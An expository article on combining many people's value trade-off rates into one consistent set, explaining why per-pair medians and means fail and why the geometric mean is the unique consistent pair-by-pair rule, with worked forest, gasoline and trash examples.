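# Combining many people's exchange rates between values into one consistent set

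## What is an exchange rate between values, and when is a set of rates consistent?

An exchange rate between values is the number of units of one good or harm that a person or group judges equal to one unit of another, such as how many gallons of gasoline equal an acre of forest or how many dollars equal a year of healthy life. People make such comparisons whenever a decision serves one aim at the expense of another, usually without putting a number on them. Decision analysts, who advise on choices with several aims, want the number. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a value trade-off as the gain on one objective that makes up for a loss on another. When a group needs these numbers, many people's answers have to be combined, and the combined answers can contradict each other even if each person's own answers are consistent.

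Conitzer, Brill and Freeman (2015), in *Crowdsourcing Societal Tradeoffs*, introduced the problem by asking how many bags of landfill trash are as bad for society as using one gallon of gasoline. They thought a single answer would help governments and households make choices that involve different harms, such as when to replace an old car with a more efficient one. It would also help set corrective (Pigovian) taxes, which discourage an activity by charging for it. If a bag of trash carries a tax of $1 and a gallon of gasoline is as bad as two bags, the gallon should carry a tax of $2.

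Their other reason is coordination. Suppose one company could easily cut its trash but cares more about gasoline, while another could easily cut its gasoline use but cares more about trash. Neither makes its easy reduction, although both might prefer that both reductions happen. An agreed rate would probably lead each company to make its easy reduction. The same reasoning applies in medicine. *Measuring value tradeoffs* (Baron, 2000) gives the example of a health-care provider that pays for every life-saving treatment whose cost per year of life is no more than its customers, on average, think worth paying.

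### Rates, reciprocals and weights

Write r(A→B) for the number of units of B that are as bad as one unit of A. If a gallon of gasoline is as bad as 2 bags of trash, then r(gallon→bag) = 2. The reciprocal rate runs the other way: one bag is as bad as half a gallon, so r(bag→gallon) = 1/2. With three quantities a further condition appears. Rates are consistent when, for every three quantities A, B and C,

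r(A→B) × r(B→C) = r(A→C).

*Rules for Choosing Societal Tradeoffs* (Conitzer, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) builds its formal model on this condition. All rates are positive numbers, and the group's final rates must satisfy the product condition, though individual voters may submit rates that fail it.

Take a person who thinks that clearing an acre of forest is as bad as using 100 gallons of gasoline, that a gallon is as bad as 2 bags of trash, and that an acre is as bad as 200 bags. Since 100 × 2 = 200, the rates are consistent. Three numbers, one per quantity, are then enough to reproduce them all:

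| Quantity | Weight | Logarithm of weight (base 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Acre of forest cleared | 200 | 2.301 |
| Gallon of gasoline used | 2 | 0.301 |
| Bag of trash created | 1 | 0 |

A weight vector lists one weight for each quantity. The rate between two quantities is the ratio of their weights, so if an acre has weight 200 and a gallon has weight 2, an acre is worth 200/2 = 100 gallons. Multiplying every weight by ten changes no ratio, so the rates determine the weights only up to a common factor.

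Rates are consistent exactly when there is a weight vector w such that every rate r(A→B) equals w_A/w_B. *Theoretical properties of the eigenvector method* (Bozóki and Csató, 2026) states this for tables of pairwise comparisons in general. If such weights exist, then r(A→B) × r(B→C) = (w_A/w_B) × (w_B/w_C) = w_A/w_C = r(A→C), so the rates are consistent. Conversely, if the rates are consistent, we can choose any quantity C, give it weight 1, and give every other quantity a weight equal to its rate into C. The product condition then gives r(A→B) = r(A→C)/r(B→C), which is w_A/w_B.

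Logarithms make the condition easier to handle because they turn multiplication into addition: log r(A→B) + log r(B→C) = log r(A→C). In the example, 2 + 0.301 = 2.301. Each quantity's score is the logarithm of its weight, so the logarithm of a rate is the difference between two scores.

Currency markets provide a real example. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) takes the exchange rates among seven currencies on 6 November 2007 and recovers one number for each currency, which it calls a "universal equivalent". Dividing one currency's number by another's gives the exchange rate between them, so the seven numbers reproduce the rates for all 21 pairs. For example, the euro's number is 2.4890 and the dollar's is 1.7097. Dividing the first by the second gives 1.4558, the quoted price of a euro in dollars.

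For n quantities there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, but n−1 well-chosen rates determine all the others. *On Orthogonal Projections on the Space of Consistent Pairwise Comparisons Matrices* (2020) traces inconsistency to the surplus comparisons. With ten activities there are 45 pairs, so someone who compares every pair gives 36 more answers than necessary, and these can disagree with the other nine. Asking only nine well-chosen questions would avoid any contradiction, but we would never find out whether the person's other answers would have been consistent with those nine.

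If every pair of quantities has a rate, checking every loop through three quantities is enough to tell whether the whole set is consistent. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* proves, in a more general setting, that if none of these loops produces a contradiction, no larger loop does either.

### What goes wrong when rates are inconsistent

Suppose a public body adopts these rates: an acre is as bad as 200 gallons, a gallon is as bad as 2 bags, and an acre is as bad as 300 bags. The first two rates together make an acre as bad as 400 bags, not 300. If the tax on a bag is $1, the tax on clearing an acre should be $400 by the first two rates and $300 by the third.

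The contradiction can reverse a choice as well as make an activity's value unclear. Suppose the body must choose between a road that clears one acre and a depot that creates 350 bags of trash. The road does less harm when both are measured in bags (300 against 350), but the depot does less when both are measured in gallons (175 against 200). Conitzer and colleagues insist on consistent rates for the group in their 2016 paper because it is otherwise unclear how to use the rates in a decision that involves three or more activities.

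Suppose the body acts on its own rates and accepts any swap that is even at those rates. It plans to clear 1 acre, but agrees to use 200 gallons of gasoline instead. It then exchanges the 200 gallons for 400 bags of trash, and the 400 bags for 400/300 = 1.33 acres of clearing. No step made matters worse by the body's own rates, but it now clears a third more forest than it planned. A second round brings the total to 1.78 acres, and five rounds bring it to 4.2.

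A body that considers two harms equally bad has no reason to swap one for the other, but a small inducement gives it one. If each new harm is 1% smaller than the amount the body considers as bad as the old one, the body sees every swap as an improvement, yet it still ends the first round with 1.29 acres cleared. Going round the loop in the opposite direction, without the 1% reductions, would shrink the clearing to 0.75 acres. That is better for the forest, but the body's rates are still inconsistent, because under them clearing 0.75, 1 or 1.33 acres is equally bad.

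Currency traders know this as triangular arbitrage. A trader changes money into a second currency, then a third, then back into the first, and breaks even exactly when the three rates multiply to 1. *Double Exponential Instability of Triangular Arbitrage Systems* (2012) credits this condition to the economist Cournot in 1838. For the public body, the product is 200 × 2 × 1/300, or about 1.33.

In real markets, a product other than 1 does not guarantee anyone a profit. *Ethereum as a Relative Asset-Pricing Problem Across Numeraires* (2026) compares the direct dollar price of the cryptocurrency ether with its dollar price calculated through bitcoin, and notes that traders may be unable to exploit a gap between them after paying fees and the spread between buying and selling prices. In the forest example, losing a little over 9% of the value on each of the three swaps would cancel the gain of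 one third. There is also no market where people trade trash for forest at a government's stated rates. The swap cycle is therefore a weak forecast of actual losses, but it does show that the three rates cannot all come from one valuation of an acre. The conflicting taxes and the reversed choice can arise without any market.

### Constant rates and marginal rates

The swap cycle also depends on the rates staying the same as the amounts grow, as does any procedure that assigns one number to each pair and applies it to projects of every size. If rates are constant and a gallon is as bad as 2 bags, then a million gallons are as bad as 2 million bags, and the total harm of a project is a weighted sum of its parts. This is a strong assumption, because the last acre of a forest may well matter more than the first.

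A marginal rate is the rate for a small change from given amounts, and it can change as those amounts change. Automated market makers, which Feys (2026) studies in *Fairness and Strategy-Proofness in Automated Market Makers*, illustrate the difference between fixed and changing rates. An automated market maker is a program that holds a pool of several crypto-assets and uses a formula to set prices from the amounts in the pool. Under a constant-sum formula, the price stays fixed until one asset runs out. Under a constant-product formula, trades must leave the product of the amounts unchanged, and an asset's price rises as the pool's stock of it falls.

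In the simplest constant-product pool, the marginal rate from A to B is the amount of B divided by the amount of A. A pool of 100 A, 200 B and 400 C has rates of 2 from A to B, 2 from B to C and 4 from A to C. If a trader adds 200 B and takes out 50 A, the pool holds 50 A, 400 B and 400 C, and the rates become 8, 1 and 8. All three rates have changed, but the rate from A to B times the rate from B to C equals the rate from A to C both before the trade (2 × 2 = 4) and after it (8 × 1 = 8).

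This result does not depend on the particular formula. As Feys points out, a marginal rate is the ratio of two slopes, one for each asset, and the slope for the middle asset cancels just as the middle weight did above. Rates can therefore change from point to point and still be consistent, as long as they are compared at the same point. Using a fixed weight vector adds the assumption that the weights are the same everywhere, which may be close enough to true for small changes around the present situation.

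People's stated rates vary with the amount, though not always for a good reason. Baron cites a study of car safety devices in which respondents offered only about 20% more for a device that cut the risk of injury by 12 in 100,000 than for one that cut it by 4 in 100,000. In his illustration, if the larger reduction is worth $120 and the smaller one $100, the price per reduction of 1 in 100,000 falls from $25 to $10. Baron treats this as insensitivity to quantity, an error in answering rather than a considered view that additional safety is worth so little. If respondents have paid too little attention to the amounts, the remedy is to get better answers from them, whereas the model should let rates vary with the amount if additional safety really is worth less.

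Rates can also vary by place. Conitzer, Brill and Freeman doubted that an acre of Amazon rainforest should count the same as an acre of the Belgrade Forest near Istanbul. Treating the two as separate activities would solve this, but every such split leaves fewer voters to judge each activity.

### Measured rates and judged rates

Some exchange rates are matters of fact. Conitzer and colleagues observe that if carbon emissions were the only thing wrong with two activities, one could measure the emissions and take the ratio. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Greenhouse Gas Equivalencies Calculator* uses a figure of 8.887 kilograms of carbon dioxide for each gallon of gasoline, and 11.8 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent for each bag of trash recycled instead of sent to landfill. On carbon alone, then, using a gallon of gasoline is as bad as sending about 0.75 of a bag of recyclable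 trash to landfill.

That figure is less reliable than it looks. The trash number measures the saving from recycling a bag, which is not quite the harm of creating one, and it uses older conversion factors between gases than most of the calculator does. It also depends heavily on the size of the bag. The agency's earlier figure was 23.0 kilograms, and the agency roughly halved it, mainly because it now assumes a 13-gallon bag instead of a 25-gallon one. With that earlier figure, a gallon of gasoline equals 0.39 of a bag, so the rate means little unless the units on both sides are fixed.

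Even a measured exchange rate between two gases depends partly on a judgment. The EPA gives methane about 28 times the warming effect of an equal mass of carbon dioxide. Such multiples compare the total extra heat each gas traps over a chosen period, commonly 100 years. Methane stays in the atmosphere for about nine years on average, while some of the carbon dioxide remains far longer, so a longer period lowers methane's multiple. Zieger, Lecompte and colleagues (2025), in *Climate change metrics*, write that these metrics are meant to provide an "exchange rate" for policies that cover several gases, and call the choice of period a value judgement with a decisive influence on the result.

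For most pairs, much more of the rate is a matter of judgment. Gasoline use adds to a country's energy dependence as well as its emissions, and no instrument can measure how much energy dependence is as bad as a bag of trash. Conitzer, Brill and Freeman concluded that such a rate has to come from a collective judgment informed by the science. They also proposed testing the procedure on questions that have a right answer. If people voting with access to expert advice arrive at the right number, there is more reason to trust the same procedure on questions that are only partly factual.

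Combining many people's answers into one requires a rule. Suppose three people put a gallon of gasoline at 1, 2 and 32 bags of trash. The median is the middle answer, 2, and it would stay at 2 if the third person said 3,200. The arithmetic mean is the sum divided by the number of answers, here 11.7, and it is that high mostly because of the third person's answer. The geometric mean is the nth root of the product of n answers, here the cube root of 64, which is 4. Its logarithm is the arithmetic mean of the answers' logarithms. Conitzer, Brill and Freeman leaned towards the median, partly because it limits the influence of any single voter. Any of these averages gives a usable rate when gasoline and trash are the only things being compared. When forest is added, the group's three rates also have to satisfy the product condition.

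## Why does taking the median or average of each rate separately fail?

For a single pair of quantities, the median is hard to improve on because it wins a majority vote against any other value. This holds if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person prefers the nearer of any two values on the same side of their own answer. For example, suppose three people equate a gallon of gasoline with 1, 2 and 3 bags of trash. The people who answered 2 and 3 would choose 2 over any lower number, and the people who answered 1 and 2 would choose it over any higher number.

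The economist Duncan Black proved this in 1948 for committees in general, and Vlek (2009) sets out the proof in *Duncan Black*. The proof holds for any odd number of voters. With an even number, the two middle answers can tie, and a chair has to choose between them.

The statistician Francis Galton had already made the argument in a letter to *Nature* about a competition in which some 800 people guessed the weight of an ox. Galton (1907) wrote that a majority of voters has already rejected every estimate except the median. He wanted juries to use the median when setting damages, and councils to use it when setting grants. He also valued the median because it resists extreme answers. *Statistical Investigations*, part of a biography of Galton, quotes his complaint that the average gives cranks voting power "in proportion to their crankiness".

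The median also gives voters no reason to exaggerate. The person who answered 3 wants a group rate higher than 2. If the group uses the mean, that person can raise the result from 2 to 3 by reporting 6. If the group uses the median, reporting 6 changes nothing, and the person can change the result only by reporting less than 2, which lowers it. Conitzer and colleagues note that voters who coordinate their answers have no reason to exaggerate either.

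Both the majority result and the protection against exaggeration depend on single-peaked preferences. Black expected voters to have such preferences about numerical quantities, such as the school-leaving age, but some voters may not. For example, someone who thinks a high gasoline tax is worthwhile but a moderate one is pointless might rank a rate of 4 bags first, 1 bag second and 2 bags last.

### Three consistent voters, inconsistent medians

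Conitzer, Brill and Freeman showed what happens when forest joins the comparison. Their three voters answer as follows:

| Voter | Acre of forest, in gallons | Gallon of gasoline, in bags | Acre of forest, in bags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| 2 | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| 3 | 200 | 3 | 600 |
| Median | 200 | 2 | 300 |

Each voter's rates are consistent because the first two multiply to give the third: 100 × 2 = 200, 300 × 1 = 300 and 200 × 3 = 600. The median rates are inconsistent because the first two give 200 × 2 = 400, but the third is 300. The public body described earlier used these median rates when it went round its cycle of swaps, so a group can end up with inconsistent rates even if none of its members makes a mistake.

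Each median comes from a different voter, the 200 from voter 3, the 2 from voter 1 and the 300 from voter 2. Voters 1 and 2 both value an acre at well below 400 bags, but for different reasons: voter 1 thinks an acre is worth few gallons, and voter 2 thinks a gallon is worth few bags. Only one voter gives a low answer on each of those two rates, so it does not pull the median down. On the rate between acres and bags, two of the three answers are low, so the median falls below 400.

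The gap is wider in a second example, from *A Better Algorithm for Societal Tradeoffs* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2019). Two of three voters say that gasoline is 2 times as bad as trash, and two say that trash is 4 times as bad as deforestation. Only one voter holds both views, and so puts gasoline at 8 times as bad as deforestation. The other two voters put it at 2 and 0.5 times as bad, so the median is 2, a quarter of the 8 that the other two medians imply.

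Making the rates consistent means changing at least one median, and a majority prefers the old value for each pair that changes. In the forest example, voters 1 and 2 would oppose raising the acre to 400 bags, voters 1 and 3 would oppose cutting the gallon to 1.5 bags, and voters 2 and 3 would oppose cutting the acre to 150 gallons.

### The arithmetic mean

Averaging does not solve the problem. The means of the three columns are 200, 2 and about 367, but 200 × 2 is 400. The mean of the products equals the product of the means only when the two sets of answers are uncorrelated. Here voter 2 gives the highest number of gallons for an acre and the lowest number of bags for a gallon, which pulls the mean for the third pair below 400. If the voters who gave high answers on one pair also gave high answers on the other, the mean for the third pair would be above 400.

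The mean can also give contradictory results, even with only two quantities. Suppose one person says a gallon of gasoline is as bad as 2 bags of trash, and another says it is as bad as half a bag. The mean is 1.25 bags per gallon, which makes a gallon worse than a bag. Expressed in gallons per bag, the same two answers are 1/2 and 2. Their mean is 1.25 gallons per bag, which makes a bag worse than a gallon.

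The same thing happens to the forest voters. If we ask them how many bags are as bad as one gallon, their answers average 2. If we ask how many gallons are as bad as one bag, they answer 1/2, 1 and 1/3, which average 0.61, so a gallon is only as bad as 1.64 bags. With a $1 tax on each bag, the tax on a gallon would be $2.00 under the first question and $1.64 under the second. Unless everyone gives the same answer, averaging always makes a harm look worse when people state its badness in units of the other harm.

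The median of an odd number of answers does not have this defect, because taking reciprocals reverses the order of the answers and leaves the same person's answer in the middle. With an even number, the usual practice of averaging the two middle answers reintroduces the defect.

### Majority cycles and court verdicts

In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet found a similar paradox in elections. Suppose one voter ranks three candidates A > B > C, a second ranks them B > C > A, and a third ranks them C > A > B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle even though each voter's ranking is coherent.

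The forest voters show no such circle when they compare single units. All three think an acre is worse than a gallon, and none thinks a bag is worse than a gallon. Their rates conflict even though their rankings do not. A circle appears once the amounts are suitably chosen. Take 1 acre, 180 gallons and 350 bags, and convert everything into bags at each voter's own rates:

| Voter | 1 acre | 180 gallons | 350 bags | From worst to least bad |
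|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 360 | 350 | gallons, bags, acre |
| 2 | 300 | 180 | 350 | bags, acre, gallons |
| 3 | 600 | 540 | 350 | acre, gallons, bags |

Two of three voters think the acre is worse than the gallons, two think the gallons are worse than the bags, and two think the bags are worse than the acre. This is Condorcet's pattern, and one can build such an example for any odd number of consistent voters whose medians break the product condition. If two medians multiply to more than the third, one can choose an amount of gasoline slightly below its median equivalent to an acre, and then an amount of trash between the third median and the product of the other two. Conversely, if majorities form a cycle over fixed amounts of three harms, the medians for those harms must be inconsistent.

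Black's theorem does not prevent this because it covers only choices along a single line. With the weight of a bag fixed at 1, a consistent set of rates for three harms still has two free numbers, the weights of a gallon and an acre. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, point out that the median result does not extend to choices in more than one dimension. They prove the weaker result that, under certain conditions, no rival that needs 64% of the votes to win can defeat the mean voter's favourite outcome.

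Another similar problem arises in court. *AND Testing and Robust Judgement Aggregation* (Filmus, Lifshitz and colleagues, 2019) summarises an example from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, with three linked cases. The law requires a ruling against C if and only if there are rulings against both A and B. Suppose one judge would rule against A and B, and therefore against C. A second would rule against only A and a third against only B, so neither would rule against C. Majority voting then produces rulings against A and B but not C, which breaks the law even though every judge followed it.

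The forest votes fit the same form if each rate becomes a yes-or-no question:

| Voter | Is an acre as bad as 200 gallons or more? | Is a gallon as bad as 2 bags or more? | Is an acre as bad as 400 bags or more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | No |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The logical link is slightly looser here than in the court example. Answering yes to the first two questions forces a yes to the third, but the reverse doesn't hold. Someone who thinks an acre is as bad as 1,000 gallons and a gallon is as bad as 1 bag would answer yes to the third question and no to the second.

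In all three settings, each person's answers are consistent, but settling each item separately gives the group results that contradict each other. A ranking gives only an order and a verdict only a yes or a no, so a group can make them consistent only by reversing a whole comparison or verdict. Rates are numbers, so the group can adjust them slightly instead. In the forest example, lowering the first two medians by about 9% and raising the third by about 10% gives 182, 1.82 and 330, which are consistent apart from rounding.

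That difference matters because the results about rankings and verdicts are severe. For rankings, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* explains that, outside the simplest cases, no procedure can do all of the following: accept any individual rankings, respect unanimous preferences, avoid always following one person, and compare two alternatives using only people's preferences between those two. For the court, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that only two kinds of rule always respect the law when the court applies the same rule to each case separately. One kind gives the same verdict whatever the judges think. The other kind finds against a party only when every member of a fixed group of judges does, and that group may be a single judge. Filmus and colleagues proved that, when the judges' opinions are random, even a rule that only almost always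 obeys the law must be close to one of these.

Whether numbers allow an escape depends on how they are linked. Claussen and Røisland, in *A quantitative discursive dilemma*, study groups that judge several quantities together with another quantity that depends on them. Suppose three central bankers agree that the interest rate should be 2% plus the economy's neutral rate plus half the output gap, which is the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level. They disagree about the inputs:

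| | Neutral rate | Output gap | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| Member 2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 4.5 |
| Member 3 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Median | 2.0 | 0.0 | 4.5 |
| Mean | 2.17 | 0.33 | 4.33 |

With the median inputs, the formula gives an interest rate of 4.0%, but the median interest rate is 4.5%. The means fit the formula because it only adds fixed multiples of the inputs, and the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. *Collective economic decisions and the discursive dilemma* (Claussen and Røisland, 2005) found that neither majority voting nor averaging can rule out such conflicts in general, and that avoiding them takes restrictive assumptions about the link between the inputs and the decision. Exchange rates multiply, so their arithmetic means can conflict. The geometric mean of each rate satisfies the product condition because the logarithms of the rates add.

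### Asking only enough pairs

A group that wants to keep the median might try a quicker repair. It could ask only enough pairs to link all the quantities, take the median on each of those, and obtain every other rate by multiplying or dividing along the chain. This avoids contradictions for a group just as it does for one person. With three quantities there are three ways to do it:

| Pairs asked | Acre, in gallons | Gallon, in bags | Acre, in bags |
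|---|---|---|---|
| Acre–gallon and gallon–bag | 200 | 2 | **400** |
| Acre–gallon and acre–bag | 200 | **1.5** | 300 |
| Gallon–bag and acre–bag | **150** | 2 | 300 |

The group calculated the rate in bold instead of asking for it. The same three people, with the same opinions, produce three different sets of rates, and the differences are large enough to change decisions. In the earlier choice between clearing one acre for a road and creating 350 bags of trash at a depot, the road counts as more harmful if the group skipped the acre–bag question, and less harmful if it skipped either of the others. The arithmetic mean has the same problem. With it, an acre is as bad as 200 gallons if the group asks directly, but about 183 gallons if it calculates the rate through bags.

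The number of minimal sets of linking pairs to choose from grows quickly, from 16 with four quantities to 100 million with ten. Conitzer and colleagues used this repair as a comparison method in their experiments and picked the linking pairs at random, which favors no set but leaves the final rates partly to chance.

If people understand gasoline and trash much better than forest, or if someone has measured one of the rates, asking about those pairs and deriving the rest may give better numbers than asking about every pair. The error in a derived rate also depends on how many rates are multiplied to get it. With ten quantities in a single line, the rate between the two ends is a product of nine medians, and if each is 10% too high, the product is about 2.4 times what it should be. If every quantity is compared with one common quantity instead, each derived rate takes at most two steps, and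 the same errors compound to at most about 21%. But the group then has to choose the common quantity, and in the forest example each of the three possible choices gives different rates.

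## Which rule can settle each pair separately and stay consistent?

If a group treats its members equally, only the geometric mean can settle each pair separately and stay consistent. If some members count for more than others, a weighted geometric mean also works, but no other rule does. A short algebraic proof shows which property the median and the arithmetic mean lack.

### From products to the geometric mean

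Let n people give the rates x₁, …, xₙ from A to B and y₁, …, yₙ from B to C. If each person is consistent, their rates from A to C are the products x₁y₁, …, xₙyₙ. A pair-by-pair rule applies some function f to each of these lists, so the group's rates are consistent only if

f(x₁, …, xₙ) × f(y₁, …, yₙ) = f(x₁y₁, …, xₙyₙ).

People may hold any consistent rates, so this has to be true for all positive numbers. f must give the same result whether we multiply each person's rates before combining them or combine the rates first and then multiply. The median fails this test, as the forest votes showed.

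A consistent rule that respects agreement, meaning that the group adopts any rate everyone gives, must use the same function for every pair. Suppose everyone thinks B and C are equally bad. Each person's rate from A to C then equals their rate from A to B. The group's rate from B to C is 1, so its rates from A to B and from A to C must also be equal. The functions for those two pairs must therefore give the same result from the same answers. Repeating the argument for other triples shows that every pair has the same function. A group therefore cannot give foresters extra weight only on pairs that involve forest, because the same weight must apply when comparing gasoline and trash.

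The next step separates the voters. With three people, the list (x₁, x₂, x₃) is the product of (x₁, 1, 1), (1, x₂, 1) and (1, 1, x₃), so f(x₁, x₂, x₃) is a product of three one-person functions, g₁(x₁) × g₂(x₂) × g₃(x₃). Each g also turns products into products. Squaring an answer therefore squares its effect, taking the square root of an answer takes the square root of its effect, and the same holds for every fractional power. If f is continuous, meaning that small changes in the answers make only small changes in the result, this leaves only g(x) = x^θ for some fixed exponent θ. With n people,

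f(x₁, …, xₙ) = x₁^θ₁ × x₂^θ₂ × … × xₙ^θₙ.

If everyone answers x, agreement requires the result to be x, so the exponents must add up to 1. Negative exponents are still possible. For example, x₁²/x₂ passes every test so far, but it turns answers of 2 and 8 into 0.5. Requiring the result to lie between the lowest and highest answers rules out negative exponents and leaves the weighted geometric means. Treating voters equally makes every exponent 1/n, which gives the ordinary geometric mean.

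Dijkstra (2011), in *On the extraction of weights from pairwise comparison matrices*, published this result for two experts. He assumed the same function for every pair and took logarithms, which turn the product condition into Cauchy's equation, F(u + v) = F(u) + F(v). Its continuous solutions are linear. Dijkstra thought the requirement that consistent input produce consistent output was his most contentious condition, but found it hard to think of arguments against it. Barzilai and Golany (1991), in *An Axiomatic Framework for Aggregating Weights and Weight-Ratio Matrices*, had already made this requirement an axiom and proved that weighted geometric means satisfy it.

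The argument needs at least three quantities, because with two there is no product condition. *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026) finds a similar threshold in a related problem, where a society combines people's rates for trading one person's interests against another's. Its axioms lead to a geometric rule, but with only two people, other kinds of average also satisfy them.

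The weighted family includes dictatorship, in which one person has exponent 1 and everyone else has 0. This is only an extreme case for rates, where a group can choose equal exponents instead, whereas the results described earlier for rankings and verdicts leave few options besides dictatorship and rule by a small group.

### The forest votes again

Applied to the three forest voters, the geometric mean gives:

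- acre to gallons: ∛(100 × 300 × 200) ≈ 181.7
- gallon to bags: ∛(2 × 1 × 3) ≈ 1.817
- acre to bags: ∛(200 × 300 × 600) ≈ 330.2

The first two rates multiply to give the third. With a $1 tax on a bag of trash, the taxes are $1.82 on a gallon of gasoline and $330 on clearing an acre, whichever pairs the group uses to calculate them. The road that clears one acre does less harm than the depot that creates 350 bags, whether the group measures harm in gallons (182 against 193) or in bags (330 against 350). The group could also skip any one of the three questions and calculate the missing rate from the other two without changing the result, unlike with the median.

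If voter 3 counts double, the exponents are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and the rates become 186.1, 2.060 and 383.4. These are also consistent.

A group could instead take the arithmetic average of people's weight vectors. The result is always consistent because it is itself a weight vector, but this method doesn't settle each pair separately. The result depends on how each person's weights are scaled, and adding an item can change the comparison between two others. Barzilai and Golany discuss an example by Belton and Gear that combines three sets of weights for options A, B and C, each scaled to add up to 1. The average weight is 0.45 for A and 0.47 for B. Then a fourth option, D, is added, with the same weight as B in every set. After rescaling, the averages are 0.37 for A and 0.29 for B, so A now ranks above B, although the ratio between their weights is unchanged in every set. With the geometric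 mean, A is worth 0.96 of B both before and after D is added.

### Aczél and Saaty's theorem

The best-known argument for the geometric mean does not mention the product condition. János Aczél, a specialist in functional equations, and the decision theorist Thomas Saaty published it in 1983. Saaty (1999), in *The Seven Pillars of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, restates their four conditions on a function that combines several people's answers about one ratio:

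| Condition | What it demands | Arithmetic mean | Median of an odd number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | Each answer has its own effect, and one fixed operation combines the effects | Yes | No |
| Unanimity | If everyone answers x, the result is x | Yes | Yes |
| Homogeneity | If every answer becomes u times as large, so does the result | Yes | Yes |
| Reciprocity | Reversing the question turns the result into its reciprocal | No | Yes |

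Homogeneity means that if a change of units multiplies everyone's rate by the same factor, it should multiply the group's rate by that factor too. For example, an acre is about 4,047 square metres, so measuring forest in square metres instead of acres divides everyone's rate from forest to gasoline by 4,047, and should do the same to the group's rate.

Aczél and Saaty proved that the first three conditions allow only the geometric mean and the power means. A power mean raises every answer to some power γ, takes the arithmetic mean, and raises the result to 1/γ. With γ = 1 it is the arithmetic mean. Adding reciprocity leaves only the geometric mean, even if reciprocity holds for just one set of answers that are not all equal. This is because reversing the question and inverting the combined answer has the same effect as changing γ to −γ. Unless all the answers are equal, a power mean rises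 with γ, so the results for γ and −γ can agree only at γ = 0, where the power mean becomes the geometric mean. Aczél and Claudi Alsina later proved the corresponding result for voters with unequal weights.

Separability is the condition that excludes the median, because it requires the result to change whenever one person's answer changes, and the median stays the same when the highest answer rises. Brunelli and Fedrizzi (2018), in *Boundary properties of the inconsistency of pairwise comparisons in group decisions*, credit Aczél and Saaty with proving that the weighted geometric mean is the only reasonable way to combine such answers. "Only reasonable" is too strong, since anyone who wants to limit the influence of extreme answers has good reason to reject separability. For exchange rates, consistency is a better argument for the geometric mean because it excludes the median without assuming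 separability. Homogeneity and reciprocity both follow from the product condition and agreement.

### The Analytic Hierarchy Process

Aczél and Saaty wanted a rule for the Analytic Hierarchy Process, Saaty's method for decisions with several criteria. People break a decision into a goal, criteria and options. They compare the criteria in pairs, rating how many times more important one is than the other on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9 (extreme). They compare the options in the same way under each criterion. Each table of comparisons yields a set of weights. To get an option's final score, they multiply its weight under each criterion by that criterion's weight and add the results.

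People who compare criteria this way do not say how much of one is worth how much of the other, so their answers are not quite exchange rates. But the answers satisfy the same product condition.

Saaty (2004), in *Decision Making*, reports a test of the method with a known answer. An audience of about 30 people estimated how much more Americans consume of one drink than another, discussing each of the 21 comparisons among seven drinks until they agreed. The resulting weights were 32.7% for water, 17.7% for coffee and 1.9% for wine, compared with 33.0%, 18.0% and 1.0% in the statistics. The audience did well on everything but wine, which it put at nearly double the true share. This was only one demonstration, and because the audience agreed on its answers together, it did not test a rule for combining separate votes.

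### Voters who contradict themselves

The theorem on pair-by-pair rules assumes that each voter is consistent. Without that assumption, no pair-by-pair rule that returns any rate everyone agrees on can guarantee consistent results. If everyone says that an acre is as bad as 200 gallons, a gallon as bad as 2 bags and an acre as bad as 300 bags, such a rule has to return those three rates, even though the first two imply that an acre is as bad as 400 bags. The group then needs a method that uses all the pairs together.

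Crawford and Williams (1985), in *The Analysis of Subjective Judgment Matrices*, imagine an expert who thinks that A has twice the merit of B and B three times the merit of C, but that A has only four times the merit of C. They recommend the row geometric mean. Write the comparisons as a table with one row and one column per item, and take the geometric mean of each row:

| | A | B | C | Row geometric mean |
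|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.000 |
| B | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 1.145 |
| C | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.437 |

The row means are the weights, so A is worth 1.75 of B, B is worth 2.62 of C, and A is worth 4.58 of C. The expert's first two answers multiply to 6, but the third answer was 4. The method closes this gap by changing all three answers by the same factor, about 1.14.

The same weights come from logarithmic least squares, which Csató (2018), in *Characterization of the row geometric mean ranking with a group consensus axiom*, states as a minimisation problem. Let a_ij be the stated rate from item i to item j, and let s_i be the logarithm of item i's weight. The method chooses the scores that minimise the sum, over all i and j, of

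(log a_ij − (s_i − s_j))².

At the minimum, the differences in each row add up to zero. If we fix the scale so that the scores add up to zero, s_i is the average of the logarithms in row i, and the weight is the geometric mean of that row.

Taking the geometric mean of everyone's answers for each pair and then calculating the weights gives the same result as calculating each person's weights first and then taking their geometric mean. Dijkstra proved that, among a broad family of methods that choose weights by minimising a smooth penalty on the errors, only the one that penalises squared logarithms has this property. If every voter is consistent, this method gives the geometric mean of the voters' rates for each pair.

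### The eigenvector method

Saaty preferred a different way of calculating weights. His eigenvector method looks for weights w and a number λ such that, for every row i,

a_i1 w_1 + a_i2 w_2 + … + a_in w_n = λ w_i.

If the answers are consistent, every term on the left equals w_i, so the true weights solve the equation with λ = n. If they are inconsistent, the method uses the solution with the largest λ.

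Saaty justified using the eigenvector by considering indirect comparisons. The rate from A to B times the rate from B to C is an indirect estimate of the rate from A to C, and longer chains give further estimates. Adding up the estimates along ever longer chains leads to the eigenvector. Dijkstra replied that this assumes one should average the products by adding them. Averaging them by multiplying instead gives the row geometric mean, for chains of any length. Saaty also argued that small errors in the answers would cause only small errors in the weights. Crawford and Williams pointed out that many other methods share this property, including one that uses only one column of the table.

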